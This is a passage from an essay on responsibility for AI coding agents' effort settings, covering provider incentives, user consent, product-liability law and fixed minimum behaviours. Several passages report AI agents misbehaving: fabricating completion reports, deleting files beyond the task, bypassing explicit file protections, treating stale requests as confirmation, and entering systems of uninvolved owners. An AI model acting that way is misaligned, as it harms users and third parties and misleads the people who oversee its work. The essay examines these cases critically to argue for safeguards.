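### Who gains from a higher default?

A provider profits more from a higher-effort default when customers pay by usage, and from a lower-effort one when they pay a flat fee. Suppose a task costs the provider $0.10 in computing at medium effort and $0.25 at high, and it charges API customers twice its computing cost. On 400 tasks a month, it earns $40 after computing costs at medium and $100 at high. If a subscriber pays a flat $100 for the same 400 tasks, the provider keeps $60 at medium and nothing at high.

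Usage limits weaken the second effect. A subscriber who exhausts the allowance every month costs the provider roughly the same at any level, but finishes fewer tasks at a higher one. The level affects the provider's costs more if the subscriber usually stays below the limit. In both cases, the provider also has to keep its customers, who may leave if the bills are too high or the work is too poor.

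Anthropic's changes fit this pattern only partly. The March release notes named subscribers on flat plans, and Pro and Max subscribers were the last to return to high effort. A company might do this to save on computing costs, or because subscribers kept complaining about delays and usage limits, which are the reasons Anthropic gave. Nine days after the reversal began, Anthropic also made xhigh the default for Opus 4.7, which is hard to explain as an attempt to save money on subscribers.

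It is just as unclear whether the financial incentive explains the API defaults. Anthropic lowered the default effort to medium for Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, which a provider that only wanted to sell more tokens wouldn't have done. But Opus 5.5 thinks more at each level, so the lower default doesn't necessarily reduce the bill. Sonnet 5.5 fits the incentive better, since its default is high in the API and medium in Claude Code, where many users pay a flat fee. Yet Anthropic also tells API customers to start Sonnet 5.5 at medium for well-specified coding tasks, which would earn it less per task.

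Customers can't easily check whether a default serves them or the provider. Claude Code hides the model's thinking unless the user expands it, and the API redacts it by default, but the customer pays for every token. At Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million output tokens, 50,000 tokens of hidden thinking cost $2. Whenever Anthropic changes a default, it could publish the average tokens per task, the share of tasks left unfinished and the share with unrequested changes, before and after the change. Ann could then see whether she was paying for better checks or just more thinking, and Ben could see whether a cheaper default would leave his work unfinished.

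## Who is responsible once the user holds the setting?

The provider decides what "low" means, but Ann selects it. If the agent then does poor work, the provider can reply that she got what she chose. Whether that is fair depends on three conditions. Ann needs control over the result, meaning that a different choice would have changed it. She needs to know what the choice does, or be able to find out without unreasonable trouble. She also needs a reasonable alternative. A cashier who hands over money at gunpoint controls her hands and knows what she is doing, but nobody blames her because she has no reasonable alternative.

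Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that people can be responsible for what they do entirely for their own reasons, even if a hidden mechanism would have forced them to do it anyway. Philosophers have debated since then whether responsibility requires having an alternative. A provider can't use Frankfurt's argument to hold users responsible for picking the low setting when it's the only one they can afford, because they pick it for lack of an alternative.

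Several parties can meet the conditions for responsibility at once. If two nurses both forget to check a dose, neither is only half to blame, even though compensation has to be divided between them.

### Low effort and unfinished work

Suppose Ben selects low effort to save money. The agent makes only the one-line patch and reports "Fixed the date test."

| | Control | Knowledge | Reasonable alternative |
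| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Provider | Trained the model on what "low" means and how to report its work | Can measure how often low-effort runs stop early | Could train the model to name skipped work at every level, and publish the rates |
| Developer | Offered the level and wrote the system prompt | Could find out with an effort sweep | Could add an independent check or require a list of unfinished steps |
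| User | Chose the level and accepted the work | Knows that "low" means less work, but not which steps the agent will skip | Could usually select medium, if his plan includes it |

Ben complains that the agent did too little and that it didn't tell him. He is largely responsible for the first problem, because he knowingly asked for less work and could have asked for more. He is less responsible for the second, because the word "low" doesn't suggest a less truthful report, and the provider and the developer could both have done more about it than he could.

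If Ben's coding tool hid the level from him, the developer who fixed it is answerable for the first complaint too.

### High effort and deleted files

Suppose Ann selects max for a difficult repair, and the agent deletes a folder of old transaction exports that looked unused. Anthropic warns on its help page that scope can expand when the level is too high, so a few extra edits shouldn't surprise her. But she can't infer from that warning that the agent might delete records. She asked for thoroughness, and the evidence that effort affects scope is mixed even for ordinary edits.

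The developer had more control than Ann did. It gave the agent permission to delete files, and could have had it work on a copy. The provider trained the agent's tendency to tidy up. Both companies can learn about such deletions from thousands of customers, while Ann learns about them by losing her own files.

Ann could have written "delete nothing", but only if she had thought of the danger. Keeping a backup would have required less foresight, because it protects even against mistakes nobody has thought of, and a bank can expect its programmers to keep one. She is therefore partly responsible for being unable to restore the folder, but much less responsible for its deletion.

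Her share would be larger if she had switched off the tool's approval prompts, which many coding tools allow, usually with a blunt warning. Unlike the effort level, which concerns how hard the agent works, that setting concerns what the agent may do without asking, so someone who knowingly switches the prompts off has accepted some risk of an unwanted action.

### The case for user control

Users know things that a provider cannot learn from a request. Ben knows that he loses a morning if the overnight run fails, and Ann knows whether she has a backup and whether the repair must be ready by Friday. A provider could ask them for this information, but a menu collects it with less trouble.

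Ann's caution and Ben's ambition are also both reasonable. A provider that removed the menu would still be choosing between them, and would probably explain the choice less.

Adults choose builders, surgeons and mortgages while knowing far less than the seller. The evidence that users often pick badly, or don't pick at all, is a good reason to improve the default and the labels, but a weaker reason to take the choice away, since people can be entitled to make a decision they aren't very good at. In *Murky Consent*, Solove (2024) severely criticizes how privacy law relies on consent, but still holds that autonomy requires some freedom to choose under imperfect circumstances and against one's own interest.

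An economic argument supports giving users the responsibility as well as the choice. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed in 1970 that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Ben can avoid most of the harm from a bad low-effort draft by reading it before he uses it. If Anthropic had to compensate every customer who skipped that check, including one who used a draft for payroll, it would raise the price of low effort or withdraw it, and Ben would no longer get cheap drafts.

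I find this case convincing for the amount of work.

 It is weaker for behavior that the setting doesn't describe, such as the misleading report and the deleted folder.

### The nearest human

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how human operators can take the blame for failures of automated systems they barely controlled. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

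One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although the plant's managers had ignored recurring problems and the control room had misled the operators. A passing test can mislead Ben in the same way, because it is the only indicator he has and it doesn't measure what he needs to know.

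Her account of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed 228 people, is closer to the problem with effort levels. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and they misread the situation. Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. This one did, so the pilots were the only part of the system that could have malfunctioned. Airbus knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but had not yet done so on this aircraft.

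Documentation can shift responsibility to the user. If it states that low effort may skip checks, an agent that skips one has performed as described, and the only mistake that remains is the user's choice of level.

Elish also discusses a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car was a Volvo, and Uber's software had disabled its built-in automatic braking. According to press coverage she cites, the braking would probably have stopped the car in time. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was likely not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Volvo, Uber and the safety driver correspond roughly to a provider, a developer who removed a safeguard and a user who was supposed to be watching.

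The analogy between Ann and the pilots is limited. The pilots had about four minutes in a cockpit full of alarms, while Ann can take her time choosing a level, read the changes and undo them. She can also choose a level to suit her budget, which a pilot doesn't do with an autopilot. Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, and she gives a counterexample. The Therac-25, a radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software error. The technicians couldn't have known about the error, and by the time the press reported the accidents, the manufacturer had already been found at fault after months of inquiry.

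A defender of settings can therefore reply that Ann is a customer choosing a service, with time to check it. This reply is good for Ann but weaker for Ben, who wakes up to several hundred changed lines and has to take over work he hasn't watched.

### Choices that have to carry too much

Privacy law has a longer record of what happens when companies give people settings and treat their choices as permission. *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (Solove, 2013) describes a system, privacy self-management, in which the law gives people rights over their data and leaves them to weigh the costs and benefits. Their consent then legitimises almost anything a company does with the data. Solove considers these rights necessary, but argues that lawmakers ask privacy self-management "to do work beyond its capabilities".

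He argues that most people don't read privacy notices, that those who do often don't understand them, and that those who understand them may lack the expertise to judge the consequences. His article also cites research in which people took more risks when they felt in control, whether or not the control was real. If this also holds for people using agents, an effort menu could make Ann check the work less carefully simply because she has chosen a setting.

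The other part applies even to rational, well-informed people. Solove compares them to a student whose teachers each assign a reasonable amount of reading for the same evening, which adds up to more than the student can finish. An agent's user faces a smaller version of this problem, because they have to set a level for each model, another for subagents, a scope instruction and a list of permissions, then set them all again after the next release.

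In his 2024 article, Solove admits that his own privacy decisions rest on "a wild guess", even after a career in the field. He no longer hopes to make consent fully informed. He proposes treating most privacy consent as "murky", between consent and no consent, so that it gives a company only a weak and limited licence. The company would also have four duties: to obtain consent appropriately, to avoid thwarting reasonable expectations, to be loyal and to avoid unreasonable risk.

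These duties fit effort settings quite well. A provider would obtain the choice appropriately if it explained any change to the default before the change affected anyone's work. It would respect reasonable expectations if "low" meant fewer checks but never a false claim that the work was complete. Loyalty would rule out a default chosen to raise the customer's bill, and the duty to avoid unreasonable risk would rule out any level at which the agent readily destroys data. Ben's choice of "low" would then permit the agent only to do less work.

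But privacy choices are harder than effort choices. Thousands of organisations hold data about the same person, and the harm may come years later, when somebody combines facts that were harmless on their own. Ben deals with one or two providers, sees at least part of the result the next morning and can change the effort level that day. A company that collects data also nearly always wants people to say yes, whereas a provider may gain from a higher or a lower effort level, depending on how the customer pays.

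A defender of user settings can add that flawed control is still worth having. In *Notice After Notice-and-Consent* (2019), Susser argues that if the problem with consent rules is that they fail to respect people's agency, taking away even partial means of strengthening it makes little sense. He would keep privacy notices for transparency without treating them as part of obtaining consent. For agents, this would mean publishing what each level of a setting does without claiming that every user who saw the page has accepted the consequences.

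### When a warning isn't enough

The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) is the American Law Institute's summary of American product-safety law. Courts often follow it but don't have to. Under section 2, a product has a defective design if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced its foreseeable risks and omitting that alternative makes the product unreasonably unsafe. Comment l adds that when a manufacturer can reasonably design a risk out, a warning that leaves much of the risk in place isn't an adequate substitute, because warnings may not reach users, and users may be inattentive or have little motivation to follow them.

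The Supreme Court of Texas applied this principle in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire v. Martinez* (1998). A mechanic mounted a 16-inch tire on a 16.5-inch wheel, and the tire exploded and injured him. A label on the tire warned against this mistake, with a picture of a worker thrown into the air. The court still upheld a verdict against the manufacturer, because a safer design existed and competitors were using it.

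By this reasoning, a provider whose agent deletes files at max effort can't just document that the scope may expand. If it can train the model to ask before deleting files, or to move them somewhere recoverable, it should do that first. Similarly, a developer who can run the agent on a copy of the files should do so before relying on a warning.

The analogy fails where the user wants the supposedly less safe version. No one wants a tire that explodes, but Ben wants quick, rough drafts. An agent that always works at high effort isn't a safer design of the product he asked for. The rule also developed around bodily injury, while most bad agent runs waste time or money.

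American product liability law also favors the defenders of settings. In *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999), a reversing school bus injured a driver in the bus company's yard. Her employer had declined an optional reversing alarm. New York's highest court ruled for the manufacturer. It held that a seller can leave a safety feature optional if the buyer knows the product well and knows the feature is available, the product is reasonably safe without it in some normal uses, and the buyer is in a position to weigh the risk for its own use.

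A company that sets low effort for its programmers after running a sweep might meet that test. A subscriber who has only seen the word "low" in a menu probably doesn't know the product well enough. The test doesn't help the provider in Ann's case, because she never had a choice between an agent that doesn't delete files and a cheaper one that does.

### What no setting should change

It makes sense to let users adjust a behavior if informed users want different things and mostly bear the consequences themselves. The amount of checking and the length of the answer usually pass this test. Honest reporting of unfinished work, confirmation before irreversible acts, and respect for systems outside the task fail it to varying degrees.

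Both companies have published documents on how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks OpenAI's own rules above developers' instructions and developers' instructions above users'. Some of OpenAI's rules are fixed, while others are defaults that developers or users can change. Since autumn 2025, the Model Spec has also included guidance that agents should work within an agreed scope of autonomy, which covers the subgoals they may pursue, the side effects that are acceptable and when they should stop for approval. The model should favor ways of reaching a goal that have fewer and more easily reversed side effects.

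The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude divides authority similarly. Anthropic sets the outer limits, developers can adjust Claude's behavior within them, and users can adjust it within the limits developers leave. Under the constitution, Claude should interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. The constitution also lists standards of a conscientious professional, including staying within what one was asked and authorized to do, being honest about what one did and didn't do, and not harming or deceiving third parties on a client's behalf. These standards cover most of the fixed minimum, and the constitution doesn't make them depend on an effort level.

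Both documents describe what the companies are aiming for, and the models don't always get there.

**Honest reporting** is the easiest of the three to defend. Ann may want a one-sentence report and Ben a page, but neither benefits from believing that unfinished work is finished. Yet developers currently have to arrange some of this themselves. Anthropic's guide to Claude Fable 5 offers an instruction telling the model to check every progress claim against a tool result and to report skipped steps and failed tests. In the company's tests, the instruction "nearly eliminated fabricated status reports", even on tasks designed to provoke them.

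That result supports using the instruction, but it also means the model sometimes fabricated reports without it. The tests were deliberately difficult, and Anthropic gives no rates, so the problem may be rare in ordinary work. Still, the instruction is only a few sentences long, and no obvious group of users would want it left out. Under comment l, the provider should probably build the behavior in.

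Confirmation is harder because Ann and Ben have different needs. Suppose a deletion has a 1% chance of being a mistake, and a mistake would destroy 600 minutes of work. The expected loss is six minutes. Ann can answer a question in one minute, so the agent should ask her. But Ben is asleep, and a question at midnight could stop his run for seven hours.

The agent can avoid this by moving the files to a holding folder and listing them in its report. If Ben needs five minutes to restore a wrongly moved file, the expected loss falls to three seconds and the work continues. Anthropic's constitution similarly recommends that on long tasks Claude look for ways to keep working while it waits for an answer, such as making its choices clear and reversible. It adds that a pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action.

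The fixed rule could therefore be that an agent never takes an irreversible step without authorisation from someone entitled to give it. The form of that authorisation can stay adjustable. For example, Ann could approve each deletion as it comes up, while Ben could authorise the agent in advance to empty one named folder.

Such a rule should depend on whether an action is irreversible, not on whether anyone requested it. For example, Anthropic reports that Fable 5 creates backup branches, which are spare copies of a project's state, without being asked. This is technically overreach, but it does little harm and would have saved Ann's folder if the folder had belonged to the project.

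Too many confirmations are also a problem. European data-protection authorities acknowledge that people who get consent requests all day develop "click fatigue" and stop reading them. Solove recalls that an American law required customers to agree to the disclosure of each video they watched, until Netflix lobbied for a single consent that lasts up to two years. But people who agree once are less likely to think of the one video they would rather keep private. If Ann has to approve 40 harmless commands a day, she may well approve the 41st without reading it, and if she selects "always allow", she won't see it at all. She is more likely to pay attention to prompts if they are reserved for irreversible steps.

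OpenAI suggests something similar for GPT-6 Astra. Under one sample prompt, the model must finish all authorised preparation before it asks for approval, so that the user approves a concrete result just before the agent publishes or deploys it. But under the same prompt, the model must not introduce approval steps "due to hypothetical risk". A developer who copies this prompt leaves the model to decide whether losing Ann's folder is a hypothetical risk or a real one.

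An agent's respect for outside systems shouldn't depend on the user's preferences, because the user usually has no right to waive it. An agent may need to read a public website or use a service for which Ben has an account. But it shouldn't use a password it finds in a nearby file to enter a colleague's account, however high the effort level or however much Ben wants the job done. Ben can't authorise that on the account owner's behalf.

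Training a model to follow a fixed rule doesn't guarantee that it always will. Kimi K3 sometimes bypassed file protection despite an explicit ban, and Opus 5 once treated an old request as fresh confirmation for deleting 120 jobs. Developers therefore also need barriers that don't rely on the model's judgment, such as accounts without permission to delete. Providers can add monitoring. OpenAI checks GPT-6 Astra's activity for signs that the model is acting against its intended purpose (misalignment) and triggers alerts. These checks don't hold up the work, so an alert may arrive after the model has deleted files.

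### People who chose no setting

The arguments for user control all assume that the person who chooses the setting bears the loss if something goes wrong. If Ann's agent introduces a date error and the bank charges thousands of customers too early, those customers didn't choose the setting or save any money from it, and they may not know that an agent was involved. In 2026, agents from more than one provider went beyond their tasks and entered computer systems whose owners had nothing to do with the work.

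Ann can't consent on their behalf. Solove quotes the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd, who writes that consent "turns a trespass into a dinner party". But that consent has to come from the householder, not from a guest.

Better information wouldn't solve this problem, as the newsvendor model shows. Ben loses 4 for each missing unit of work and 1 for each excess unit. Suppose other people also lose 3 for each excess unit, because some of the extra actions affect their systems.

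| Level | Ben's loss | Other people's loss | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 62.5 | 37.5 | 100 |
| 80 | 40 | 96 | 136 |

When everyone's losses count, missing and excess units do equal harm, so the best level is 50. Ben does best at 80. He gains 22.5 by moving there, and other people lose 58.5. In this example, his choice is bad for everyone else even though he has full control, perfect knowledge of the average results and a reasonable alternative.

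One remedy is to make Ben pay for the harm. Drivers choose their own speed and are legally liable for the accidents they cause. If Ben had to pay the additional 96, he would choose 50 himself. This is fair for harm he can foresee and afford to compensate. It doesn't work as well if the agent breaks into a hospital's server to finish a web page, which he didn't request and couldn't pay for. The driver in the bus case had a similar grievance, because her employer had declined the alarm and the bus hit her.

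Fixed limits protect outsiders even if Ben doesn't think of them. The limits also restrict him little, because he can still choose how thoroughly the agent works on his own systems.

### What the law and the contracts provide

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products even if the victim can't prove negligence. Member states have to adopt it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. Older products stay under the 1985 directive. The new directive expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems and software supplied over the internet, but exempts free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity.

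According to a recital in the directive, part of the introductory text that explains the law, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. Manufacturers can't exclude their liability by contract either. If the injured person was also at fault, a court can reduce or refuse compensation, so a provider might argue that a user who selected max and kept no backup contributed to the loss. The fault of another party, such as a developer, doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the injured person.

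But the directive covers only some kinds of loss, and only people, not companies, can claim under it. This table applies it to invented examples, assuming the victim can show a defect.

| Loss | Covered? |
| --- | --- |
| An agent deletes Ben's family photos, and he has no copy | Yes, as destroyed private data |
| An agent deletes a prototype that Ben is building for his business | No, because he uses the data professionally |
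| An agent deletes the bank's transaction records | No, for the same reason, and because the bank is a company |
| Ann loses an hour to an unfinished repair | No, because she suffers no injury or covered property damage |
| A fault in an agent's code makes a medical device injure a patient | Yes, as personal injury |

The directive therefore gives Ben no remedy for work left unfinished at low effort, and gives most professional users little remedy when their agents delete files. It gives more protection to outsiders who are physically injured or lose private data. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. This could help victims considerably because the provider holds most of the information about what a level does.

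In the United States, courts disagree about whether software is a product, and tort law generally leaves purely financial losses to contract law. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal refused to let a company avoid responsibility by blaming its software. Air Canada's chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about a discount, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay.

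For Ann and Ben, most of the answer is in the provider's terms. Anthropic's consumer terms from late 2025 made users responsible for actions the service takes based on their requests. OpenAI's terms for users outside Europe capped its liability at the greater of $100 or what the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Both rules applied equally to a subscriber who never opened the effort menu and one who selected max. The owner of a server that the agent broke into hadn't agreed to either contract and could still sue the provider, the developer or Ben.
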